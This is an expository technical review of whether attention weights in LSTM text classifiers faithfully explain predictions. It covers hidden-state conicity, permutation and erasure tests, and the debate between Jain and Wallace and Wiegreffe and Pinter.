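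High conicity alone is weak evidence that attention weights are interchangeable, as question answering shows. The question affects the output only through the attention weights, so each word in a passage has the same logits for every question. Those logits must differ enough between words for the weights to determine the answer. Mohankumar and colleagues' vanilla LSTM answered 99.1% of the questions in bAbI 1 correctly, so its attention weights must matter a great deal there, however closely its hidden states align.

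If $w$ pointed in a random direction, conicity would be a reasonable guide to the spread of the per-word logits within a single text. With hidden states of length 1, the typical ratio of that spread to the size of the average logit would be $\sqrt{1 - \mathrm{conicity}^2}/\mathrm{conicity}$. At a conicity of 0.995, the spread would typically be a tenth of the average's size, but at 0.7 the two would be about equal.

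However, $w$ is learned rather than random, and the way training shapes the hidden states gives a better reason to expect similar logits within a text. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of the logit with respect to $h_t$ is $\alpha_t w$. So when training raises the logit of a positive review, it pushes every hidden state in the review in the same direction, $w$, in proportion to its attention weight.

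Sun and Lu analysed this process mainly in models without an LSTM, where attention averages the word embeddings directly. A neutral word such as "the" appears equally often in positive and negative texts, so the pushes cancel and its polarity score stays near zero. In an LSTM, the hidden state for "the" also depends on the surrounding text, so the pushes need not cancel. The state can come to represent "this is a positive review" and have a positive logit. If this happens throughout a review, the direction that the hidden states share is the one that decides the label, so shuffling the attention weights will have little effect. Tutek and Šnajder's measurements of per-word probabilities fit this account.

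This makes Mohankumar and colleagues' conclusion hold for some classifiers, but it requires a stronger premise than theirs. The hidden states must have similar components along $w$, and the conicity calculation does not use $w$.

### When the weights are nearly equal

A permutation test reorders a model's existing attention weights, so its result also depends on how uneven those weights are. If every word in a text has almost the same weight, shuffling the weights barely changes the model's output, even when the hidden states are very different.

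The effect has an exact size. Over all possible shuffles of the weights in an $m$-word text, the average logit is the plain average of the per-word logits, and the variance is

$$\frac{m}{m-1}\left(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 - \frac{1}{m}\right)s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the per-word logits. The bracket is zero for equal weights and grows as the weight concentrates on fewer words. For "The acting was wonderful.", with 78% of the weight on one word, the shuffled logits have a standard deviation of $0.73s$. For a 200-word review with all its weight spread evenly over 20 words, it is $0.21s$. The same variation among per-word logits would thus produce a much weaker response in the review.

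Sun and Lu deliberately produced nearly equal attention weights by dividing the attention scores by a very large scaling factor before the softmax. In their model without an LSTM, raising the factor from 10 to 10,000 left accuracy on IMDB almost unchanged, at 89.3% compared with 89.2%, while accuracy on SST fell from 82.2% to 79.6%. The model could still classify well because words strongly associated with one label had large polarity scores. Shuffling the weights in such a model would have little effect because they are nearly equal, whether or not the words' vectors are similar.

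The two causes can also occur together, because the attention layer computes its scores from the hidden states. Two identical states always get the same weight, and two similar ones get similar weights unless the attention layer magnifies their differences. The model may therefore never produce "very different weights" on nearly identical hidden states. A weight 20 times as large as another requires a score gap of about 3, so the attention layer must have responded to some difference between the two states, which the output layer may or may not use.

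Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raise a related objection to Jain and Wallace's experiments. Those experiments detach the weights from the parameters that compute them and look for a separate alternative for each text, whereas a real attention layer must produce the weights for every text with one set of parameters. The objection matters for claims that alternative weights exist, but it does not affect the bounds above, because if no weights can change the output much, the weights the model can produce cannot either.

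### Exact alternatives from counting dimensions

Different attention weights can give the same context vector even when the hidden states are not alike. For example, if three words have the single numbers −1, 1 and 3 as hidden states, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average of 1. The conicity of this set is only 0.33. Adding the same number to all three states can change the conicity, but the two sets of weights would still give equal averages.

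*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) proved the general result by counting equations. If each hidden state has $d$ numbers, a change to the attention weights of an $m$-word text must satisfy $d$ equations to leave the context vector unchanged, and one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. When $m > d + 1$, there are more unknowns than equations, so some non-zero change satisfies them all. The softmax makes every weight positive, so any small enough multiple of that change keeps them positive, and infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same context vector. If nearly all the weight is on one word, though, the possible changes may be tiny.

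Their proof concerns transformers, which run several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. In BERT, a widely used transformer, each head averages vectors of only 64 numbers, so the condition holds for texts of 66 or more tokens (words or pieces of words). Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, note that the proof omits how a head computes its weights. A head multiplies two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to get its scores, and short vectors limit which patterns of scores are possible. The head may therefore be unable to produce an alternative set of weights that exists mathematically. They still conclude that long texts are prone to having non-unique weights.

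The same count applies to an LSTM classifier. The hidden states in Mohankumar and colleagues' models have 256 dimensions for most datasets, so the threshold is 258 words. The average CNN article and the hospital summaries are much longer than that. The texts in SST, SNLI and Tweets are far shorter, so this result cannot explain why shuffling would leave a model's output unchanged on those datasets.

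But the prediction contains much less information than the context vector. A classifier with two labels has only one logit, so the weights can change without changing the prediction as long as they still sum to 1 and give the same logit. These are only two equations, so any text of three or more words has infinitely many sets of weights that give the same prediction. If the per-word logits are −1, 1 and 3, both sets of weights above give a probability of 73%, although the middle word has the highest weight in one and the lowest in the other. The weights still matter in this example, since putting all the weight on the first word would give 27% and putting it all on the third would give 95%.

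The existence of an alternative heatmap with the same prediction is therefore weak evidence against attention. Jain and Wallace open with a negative review in which the model's own weights highlight "waste", while an alternative they constructed highlights "was" and gives the same output of 0.01. Counting equations gives reason to expect some such alternative, though perhaps not one so different. Random shuffles of the weights provide stronger evidence because they are not chosen to preserve the prediction, yet they changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006.

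Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect because it cancels when a head averages its vectors. The subtraction changes nothing for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. For longer texts, the correlation between raw and effective attention fell as length increased. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention peaked on a special token that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. This fits an earlier suggestion by other researchers that attention to this token generally has no effect.

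Effective attention can include negative weights, which are hard to interpret as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, modified it so that the weights still sum to 1, and argued that the resulting "efficient attention" can never be negative. This is false for states of −1, 1 and 3 with attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, where their formula gives 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. The new weights preserve the output and the sum, so the method still removes the part of attention that has no effect on the output, but its results are not always probabilities.

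### Two ways for attention to be uninformative

The argument so far concerns whether the weights affect the output. Even when they affect it strongly, an attention heatmap can mislead the reader, because it shades words while the weights apply to hidden states, and a hidden state may no longer represent the word at its position.

Suppose an LSTM always responds to a word one step late, so that in "The acting was wonderful." the hidden state at the full stop encodes the positive sentiment. Attention puts most of its weight there. Shuffling the weights or removing that state changes the prediction, so the weights are faithful to the hidden states, but the heatmap highlights the full stop rather than "wonderful".

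Conversely, in "a great, wonderful film", the hidden states for "great" and "wonderful" might each represent their own word perfectly and have the same per-word logit, so swapping their attention weights would not change the output. Naim and Asher consider such cases potentially harmless in text classification.

Mohankumar and colleagues connect both faults to high conicity. On Yelp, their vanilla LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up only 11.0% of the tokens. They suggest that the hidden states may summarize the whole context instead of representing specific words. If every state were the same summary, conicity would be near 1. But high conicity can also come from an offset shared by all the states, so it is not good evidence that they have lost information about specific words.

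*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) provides more direct evidence. It uses gradients to measure how strongly each input word influences each hidden state, and summarizes the results as a score from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). Bidirectional LSTMs scored 0.71 on IMDB, 0.75 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.93 on SST. So in an SST sentence, nearly all the words influence a hidden state about equally. However, the score reflects how words affect the hidden state's length but not its direction. Attention weights also agreed notably better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words, as one would expect if much of attention's unreliability comes from how words are mixed into hidden states.

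Sun and Lu also tried a scaling factor of 0.001, which multiplies the attention scores by 1,000 and should put almost all the weight on one word unless training shrinks the scores to compensate. They report accuracy for two encoders, an LSTM and a simple layer that transforms each word separately.

| Dataset | Encoder | Accuracy, factor 10 | Accuracy, factor 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | LSTM | 81.7% | 79.8% |
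| SST | Word by word | 80.8% | 67.9% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| IMDB | Word by word | 89.6% | 73.3% |

The word-by-word models lost 13 to 16 points, while the LSTMs lost almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that a single LSTM hidden state already contains most of the information the classifier needs, so it hardly matters which one attention selects. Sun and Lu did not report how concentrated the weights were in these runs, so this explanation is an inference.

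Training a classifier does not discourage such summaries. As Tutek and Šnajder note, the model is trained only to predict the correct label, and nothing in that objective rewards keeping information about each word in that word's hidden state. They call the movement of information between hidden states "lateral information leakage".

Whether a vector still represents its word can depend on the measure, because a vector can retain enough information to identify the word while most of its content comes from elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues found that a linear transformation of BERT's final-layer vectors was enough to identify 93% of the original tokens, picking each from among the tokens in the same text. Yet by a gradient measure, the token at a given position typically accounted for only 10.7% of the total influence on its own final vector.

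Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, conclude that attention is the wrong tool for finding important words. Attention weights describe only one point in the calculation, and the encoder may already have mixed the words together by then. Saliency methods such as gradients typically trace the whole path from word embeddings to output. This objection would hold even if every change in the weights changed the prediction. Lowering conicity could make the weights affect the prediction more without restoring the link between each hidden state and its word, and a permutation test would not show whether that link had been restored.

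## How similar hidden states are in trained LSTMs

Mohankumar and colleagues trained vanilla LSTMs, which read the text in one direction, on all 12 datasets and measured the conicity of their hidden states. The hidden states had 256 dimensions, or 128 for bAbI. Average conicity ranged from 0.43 on bAbI 3 to 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups and Tweets, well above the baseline for random directions on every dataset.

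Because the baseline depends on text length, average pairwise cosine gives a fairer comparison between datasets. Conicity is 0.59 above its baseline on Diabetes and only 0.43 above it on SST, yet the hidden states are more alike on SST. Since the square of the baseline $b$ is roughly $1/m$ for texts of $m$ words, a conicity of $c$ converts to

$$\bar{p} \approx \frac{c^2 - b^2}{1 - b^2}.$$

For SST this gives $(0.68^2 - 0.25^2)/(1 - 0.25^2) = 0.43$.

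| Dataset | Conicity | Random baseline | Average pairwise cosine | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 54° |
| Tweets | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 55° |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 62° |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 65° |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 68° |
| bAbI 1 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 73° |
| QQP | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 74° |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 75° |
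| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 75° |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 76° |
| bAbI 2 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 77° |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 78° |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 78° |
| bAbI 3 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 80° |

The last two columns are estimates that assume hidden state vectors of equal length. Using text lengths instead of baselines gives nearly the same results, except for bAbI 1, where the published length of 8 words would give a cosine of 0.22. With the average text lengths that Tutek and Šnajder report for their versions of the data, the cosine is 0.43 for SST (17 words) and 0.59 for 20 Newsgroups (164 words). The true averages are probably a little higher than those in the table, because unequal vector lengths and variation between texts both tend to lower the estimate.

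### Is the cone narrow?

Mohankumar and colleagues describe the hidden states as lying in a narrow cone and being very close to each other. "Narrow cone" is fair in the sense that the states are far more aligned than chance would explain, even on the datasets near the bottom of the table. A typical state on CNN is about 63 degrees from the mean, and in 256 dimensions fewer than one random direction in a trillion would be that close to a given direction.

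The states are still too far apart to support the geometric argument. Even on 20 Newsgroups, two typical states are 54 degrees apart, and on half the datasets the angle is 75 degrees or more. The states are not near-collinear on any of the datasets. If every state were within 10 degrees of the mean, conicity would be at least 0.98.

Some of the states within a text could still be nearly collinear. Suppose the states in a long review form two equal groups, where states in the same group point in the same direction and states in different groups are perpendicular. Conicity would be 0.71, close to the 0.69 measured on IMDB. Five such groups would give 0.45, the value for CNN. Moving attention within a group would change almost nothing, while moving it between groups could change a lot. Conicity does not distinguish this pattern from one in which all pairs of states are moderately similar.

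### Carrying the memory forward

One likely cause of similarity is the LSTM's memory, which can change little from word to word when the forget gate is near 1.

In this example, an LSTM's memory starts at (1, 0.2), with an input gate of 0.3 and an output gate of 1. The candidate updates from the next two words are (−0.5, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.9), which point in nearly opposite directions. With a forget gate of 0.9, the first entry of the memory after word 1 is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.75$.

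| | Memory, forget gate 0.9 | Hidden state | Memory, forget gate 0.1 | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.2) | (0.762, 0.197) | (1, 0.2) | (0.762, 0.197) |
| After word 1 | (0.75, 0.42) | (0.635, 0.397) | (−0.05, 0.26) | (−0.050, 0.254) |
| After word 2 | (0.735, 0.108) | (0.626, 0.108) | (0.055, −0.244) | (0.055, −0.239) |

When the forget gate is 0.9, each hidden state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the previous one. At 0.1, the similarities are 0.06 and almost −1, because each state mostly reflects the latest word.

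This explains why neighbouring states are alike, but conicity depends on all pairs, including words far apart. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) explains that old memory decays exponentially. At a forget gate of 0.9, only 12% is left after 20 words. *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) describes the memory of a simplified LSTM as a weighted sum over past words, and notes that a word's weight can only fall as the text goes on, which favours nearby words.

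A simple model shows how slow the forgetting would have to be. Suppose the memory starts empty, the forget gate has a constant value $f$, and every word adds an equal amount of material in a random direction. The cosine between the memories after words $s$ and $t$, with $s$ the earlier, is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{f^{-2s} - 1}{f^{-2t} - 1}},$$

which is close to $f^{\,t-s}$ after the first few words. Averaged over all pairs, this matches the estimated cosine for SST if $f$ is about 0.88. IMDB needs 0.99 and Diabetes needs 0.998. If nothing were ever forgotten, the average for a long text would be about 0.67, which is higher than any value in the table. Carrying the memory forward could therefore account for all the measured similarity, but only with very slow forgetting in long texts. A forget gate of 0.88 would give an average cosine below 0.01 on Anemia, where the estimate is 0.21.

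Are trained forget gates that close to 1? Mohankumar and colleagues do not report gate values, and evidence from other LSTMs is mixed:

- Many LSTMs start with a bias towards remembering. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, positive starting biases put the forget gate close to 1 at the beginning of training. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) cites a successful starting bias of 1, but when the gate's other inputs are zero, that gives a value of only 0.73. A gate of 0.99 needs a bias of 4.6.
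- In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018), the gate values of a trained standard LSTM were spread fairly evenly, with no concentration near 1. A modified LSTM, trained to push its gates towards 0 or 1, tended to forget at punctuation, conjunctions and clause boundaries, which would make states in different clauses less alike.
- *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015) examined LSTMs that read text one character at a time. No memory entry had a forget gate that was consistently near 0, and one entry decayed slowly over each line, in effect tracking the line's length.

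Tutek and Šnajder describe the LSTM as biased towards forgetting, since its gates cannot be expected to stay fully open. However, an even spread of gate values in a pooled histogram does not show how quickly the LSTM forgets, because the same spread can arise in two ways. Some entries may always have a gate near 1, in which case they can keep information for hundreds of words and build up large values that dominate the cosine. Or every entry's gate may vary widely from word to word, in which case the memory fades within a few words.

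*The RNN Homunculus* (2026) points out that the average forget gate does not show whether an LSTM preserves its hidden state, because the input gate, the new material and the output gate affect the state too. It therefore measured changes in the hidden state directly, and found that an LSTM that had learned a long-term memory task changed its state less at uninformative tokens than at informative ones. If sentiment classifiers learn to do the same, long runs of neutral words will produce similar states.

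### A running summary

Distant states can also be similar because the words of a text add something in common. When memory fades slowly, this shared part accumulates while the unrelated parts partly cancel. Suppose every word adds the same vector of length 0.2 and a random vector of length 1. With no memory, two distant states would have a cosine of 0.04. With a forget gate of 0.9, the shared part grows to a length of 2 and the random part to only 2.3, so the cosine rises to 0.43. States far apart in a text can therefore be similar without a forget gate as high as 0.99.

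The part that the hidden states share could be a fixed offset, for example from the bias $b_c$, that is the same in every text and irrelevant to the label. It could also be evidence about the particular text, such as a series of positive phrases, in which case each hidden state is a running summary. A classification loss favours such summaries over a record of each word. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the states summarize the context, but this is a conjecture, and their 2020 slides call it only a "possible reason" for the attention on punctuation. In a one-directional LSTM, only the last state can summarize the entire text.

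The best evidence for running summaries comes from studies of other networks. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) looked for fixed points in trained networks, which are states that the network would keep unchanged, and found that they lay approximately along a line. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) summarizes this research: the position along the line tracks the evidence so far, and with $N$ classes the line becomes a shape with $N-1$ dimensions. This supports the idea that hidden states are running summaries, but it does not necessarily mean that the attention weights are interchangeable. The position on the line decides the label, so if it moves a long way during a review, early and late states will give very different predictions. The result may also apply less well to models with attention,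 which can pick up evidence wherever it occurs and need not carry it to the end.

Tutek and Šnajder tested single hidden states in bidirectional LSTMs with attention. For correctly classified texts, they calculated the probability the model would give the right label if all the attention were on one word, then averaged over words. An average of 0.5 would mean that a typical state gives both labels about equal probability. The averages with additive attention were 0.81 on 20 Newsgroups, 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on Anemia. So the summary account fits 20 Newsgroups well, but on Anemia a typical state carries little information about the label. Among these four datasets, conicity is also highest on 20 Newsgroups and lowest on Anemia, although the two papers measured different models.

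The differences between tasks support the same conclusion. The estimated pairwise cosine averages 0.39 over the eight single-text datasets and 0.24 over the six results for pairs of texts. A single summary is not enough for question answering, because the hidden states have to represent different facts separately. But two single-text datasets, Amazon and Anemia, have lower values than SNLI and QQP, which use pairs of texts. The groups also differ in text length and, for bAbI, in model size.

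LSTMs may also produce similar hidden states without being trained to classify. Ethayarajh measured ELMo, a two-layer bidirectional LSTM trained to predict words, and found that the states within a sentence were more similar in its upper layers, even after subtracting the similarity of random words. That correction is too small, so the amount of similarity is hard to interpret, but the increase across layers suggests that an LSTM can produce similar states even when its training rewards information about individual words.

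### Missing comparisons

The most useful additional measurement for separating these causes would be the average cosine between hidden states from different texts. If it were as high as the average within texts, the shared direction would be a fixed offset rather than a summary of the text. Mohankumar and colleagues compare their results only with random directions, which is a weak baseline because an LSTM's states share the same biases and gates whatever text it reads.

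An untrained LSTM reading the same texts would show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture. The closest evidence is *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), which studied LSTMs with random weights and no input. Raising the forget gate's bias was enough to make the network's state change slowly, so slow change does not depend on training. The paper did not measure conicity, and it does not establish whether the result holds for trained networks that receive input.

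There is also no matching conicity figure for bidirectional LSTMs, which Jain and Wallace used in the experiments that the theory is meant to explain. Joining a forward and a backward state could raise or lower conicity. Every joined state can draw on the whole text, which could make the states more alike. But the forward half is based on only a few words near the start of a text, and the backward half on only a few near the end, which could keep the states different.

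The published values are averages for each dataset and don't show how much conicity varies between texts. An average of 0.68 on SST could mean that nearly every sentence is close to 0.68, or that half are at 0.95 and half at 0.41. In a 19-word sentence, two typical states would be 26 degrees apart at a conicity of 0.95 and 83 degrees apart at 0.41, so the geometric argument might work for one half of the sentences and fail for the other.

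The slides present as a "key insight" that LSTM states have high conicity and that attention would "hence" not be faithful. This is a stronger claim than the paper's "one of the potential reasons". Testing that link would require measuring each text's conicity and how much the output changes when its attention weights are shuffled, then comparing texts of similar length and model confidence. Mohankumar and colleagues report conicity by dataset and group their shuffling results by the largest attention weight, so their results do not show whether shuffling changes the output least for texts with the most similar hidden states.

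## What happens when attention weights are shuffled or hidden states removed

Mohankumar and colleagues suggested that high conicity is one reason changing an LSTM's attention weights often has little effect on its output. The size of that effect varies greatly between datasets, which gives a rough way to check the explanation.

### The permutation test

Jain and Wallace trained single-layer bidirectional LSTMs on text classification, question answering and SNLI. For each test text, their permutation test has three steps:

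1. The trained model computes its hidden states, attention weights and output as usual.
2. The weights are dealt out to the words at random 100 times. The hidden states stay fixed, and the output layer produces a new output each time.
3. The result for the text is the median of the 100 total variation distances (TVDs) between the new outputs and the original.

Jain and Wallace plotted this median against the largest attention weight in the text, because shuffling nearly equal weights reveals little. They found many texts with a large top weight but a small median change. A heatmap of such a text highlights a few words, yet giving their weight to other words barely changes the model's output.

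The Diabetes dataset was the main exception. Shuffling changed the output a great deal when the model had predicted diabetes, but much less when it had predicted no diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that this is because a few words in the record are near-certain signs of the diagnosis. Shuffling also changed the output on the CNN dataset, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out from the same plots.

A median can miss large effects. If 60 of the 100 shuffles barely change the output and the other 40 reverse it, the median change is close to zero. A small median therefore shows that a typical shuffle has little effect on the output, but another set of weights might still change the prediction.

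Jain and Wallace suspected the encoder, which "may entangle inputs in the hidden space". As evidence, they compared two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention weight and one by gradient. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With the LSTM, the average τ was about 0.4 on SST and 0.1 on 20 Newsgroups. With an encoder that processes each word separately, it was 0.69 and about 0.65, respectively.

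Part of that gap follows from how the models are built. When each hidden state depends only on its own word and the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient for word $t$ is $\alpha_t$ times another factor, so the two rankings must agree to some extent. In an LSTM, a word also affects the output through other words' hidden states, which have their own attention weights. The comparison supports the idea that mixing information between words weakens attention as an explanation, but it is not evidence about conicity. Tweets and 20 Newsgroups had the same conicity, 0.77, in Mohankumar and colleagues' models. Yet in Jain and Wallace's models, Tweets had an average τ of 0.45, among the highest for single-text datasets, and 20 Newsgroups had the lowest.

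### Searching for a different heatmap

Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own while keeping the output within a TVD of 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights with a JSD close to 0.69. The search failed mostly on positive Diabetes cases. Such weights were only slightly harder to find when the model's largest attention weight was high.

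These results are weaker evidence than the shuffles, because a two-label model almost always has alternative weights that give the same output. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. They also accept that a prediction can have several good explanations, though they would want a heatmap to show all of them.

### Are detached weights a fair test?

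Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the conclusions drawn from altered weights, because these weights do not come from a real attention layer. They also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that finding a second one does not make the first false. They proposed four tests of their own.

**Uniform weights.** They first trained models whose attention weights were always equal. The table compares the resulting loss with the loss Tutek and Šnajder found when they made the weights equal after normal training. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found, and runs here from 0 to 100. In AG News, a dataset of news articles, the model must tell business from world news.

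| Dataset | F1 with learned weights | Change if equal during training | Change if equal only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 94.2 | −0.8 | −9.8 |
| SST | 83.1 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| IMDB | 90.2 | −2.3 | −10.0 |
| Anemia | 93.8 | −3.9 | −21.6 |
| Diabetes | 77.5 | −6.9 | F1 falls to 0 |

The first three columns come from Wiegreffe and Pinter, who concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets from their later tests. But a trained model may use attention even if it could have learned the task without it. A model trained with equal weights learns to encode the evidence so that an equal average picks it up, whereas a model trained with attention may come to depend on attention. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) found the same gap within one study, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*.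 On IMDB, equal weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when used throughout and by 6.3 points when imposed after training.

**Random seeds.** Wiegreffe and Pinter next retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention weights vary by chance. The weights hardly changed on SST but varied widely on negative Diabetes cases, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights there. But stable weights are not necessarily faithful. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, describes a source of information that consistently drew attention even though removing it reduced the error.

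If the LSTM's attention weights are arbitrary, they should not help another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by giving the weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately and comparing its F1 score with those of several alternatives.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40.4 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 86.3 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 69.9 | 92.0 | 81.7 | 88.8 |
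| Taken from the LSTM | 75.3 | 93.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 50.3 | 93.2 | 59.2 | 70.0 |

The simple classifier performs better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out useful words. This does not show that the LSTM used those words in the way the heatmap implies. Its attention layer works from hidden states that already contain information from much of the text, so the weights can pass part of the LSTM's conclusion to the classifier, for instance by favouring negative words in a review that the LSTM has already classed as negative.

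**A trained adversary.** The last row of the table comes from their fourth test, which addresses their first objection. They trained a second complete model to imitate the first model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible from the first model's. The second model had to do this for every text with one set of parameters, so the alternative weights came from a real attention layer.

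Such models exist. On SST, the adversary's weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.51, while its outputs differed by a TVD of 0.036, barely more than the 0.032 for a model trained only to imitate. Manipulation was harder on Diabetes, where raising the JSD to 0.65 reduced F1 to 69.0, from 77.9 with imitation alone. On all four datasets, attention was harder to manipulate by training a model than by Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search. The adversary's weights also worked poorly in the simple classifier, except on Anemia.

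Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed part of what they had set out to challenge. They wrote that these adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation in attention. AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) reports that they advised against "a one-size-fits-all stance".

Tutek and Šnajder doubted that the adversary test proves much. An adversary trained to copy another model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, so it tends to learn the same patterns in the data and perhaps similar attention. And without knowing which words justify a label, nobody can tell whether very different weights are a bad explanation or a second good one. They agreed that it is not necessarily a fault if a prediction stays the same when the weights are shuffled, but they counted sensitivity to shuffling in attention's favour, because it means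 fewer heatmaps are compatible with the same prediction.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the status of attention as an explanation contested, and notes that the early studies mostly examined classifiers. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections weaken the permutation test less than the search for alternative weights, because the test measures only how much a trained model's output depends on which token gets which attention weight.

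### One text or two

Vashishth and colleagues argued that researchers debating whether attention explains a model's predictions had generalized from an unrepresentative kind of task. They shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent models, on tasks that take one text as input and tasks that take two, and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Dataset | Texts | Accuracy | Accuracy after shuffling |
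|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| SST | 1 | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| IMDB | 1 | 90.7% | 85.6% |
| Yelp | 1 | 66.7% | 58.9% |
| SNLI | 2 | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 61.1% | 33.5% |
| CNN | 2 | 63.4% | 8.6% |
| bAbI, one fact | 2 | 96.1% | 28.3% |

Shuffling attention weights reduced the SNLI and MultiNLI models almost to guessing among three possible answers. The IMDB model, which chooses between two answers, kept about seven-eighths of its advantage over guessing.

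Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attention to a gate, which multiplies a signal by a number computed from that same signal. In tasks with one text, each weight depends only on the hidden states it multiplies, so the attention layer can be rewritten as a kind of gate. In tasks with two texts, the weights also depend on the second text, so the layer can't be rewritten this way. They conclude that the weights in single-text tasks are not really attention and do not reflect the model's reasoning.

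The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Gates can matter a great deal. The forget gate, for example, is one of the most critical parts of an LSTM. A simpler explanation is that in their basic two-text model, as in Mohankumar and colleagues', the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights, so after a shuffle the classifier has effectively read only one of the two texts. The result shows that these weights carry essential information, not that the hidden states differ more from one another in two-text tasks.

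A small study with human judges separates this kind of dependence from plausibility. Annotators looked at the three words with the most attention in 200 examples from each of two datasets and judged whether those words were relevant to the prediction. Half of the examples had shuffled weights.

| | Top words relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDB, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
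| bAbI, original weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

On IMDB, the original heatmaps usually made sense to people, but the model's accuracy hardly depended on this. It was still right 84% of the time with nonsensical weights. On bAbI, the model lost its accuracy when the weights stopped making sense.

### Removing hidden states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith tested attention by erasing hidden states rather than moving weights between them. They set the erased states' attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest so that the context vector would not shrink to a size that never occurred in training. Their main models used a recurrent encoder similar to an LSTM and classified text from Yahoo Answers, IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten classes.

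Serrano and Smith first removed one sentence at a time from models that attend to whole sentences. In 84% to 90% of texts, removing the sentence with the most attention didn't change the decision, and neither did removing a randomly chosen one. This is more surprising because the models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. They suggest that redundancy is part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. In another 8% to 12% of texts, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing the random one didn't. This was far more common than the reverse, so the largest weight tends to mark a more important sentence.

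The comparison with a random item is essential. *CVTA* (2026), which presents a model for predicting irregularly timed measurements, applies the same procedure to hospital data. Removing the three variables with the most attention raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. The increase shows that these variables matter, but testing whether attention ranks them correctly requires comparing it with the increase from removing other variables.

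Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of their 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

The per-word logits introduced earlier help to explain why. Take a model with two labels and no bias in its output layer. After someone removes a set $S$ of hidden states, the logit is

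$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_{t \notin S}\alpha_t z_t}{\sum_{t \notin S}\alpha_t}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the decision changes exactly when the numerator changes sign. The quickest way to change it is to remove the states with the largest $\alpha_t z_t$ in favour of the predicted label. Ranking by attention uses only $\alpha_t$, which ignores which label a state supports, while ranking by gradient uses only $z_t$. Ranking by their product is the best possible order in this two-label case. In Serrano and Smith's tests with more labels, it often changed the decision with slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

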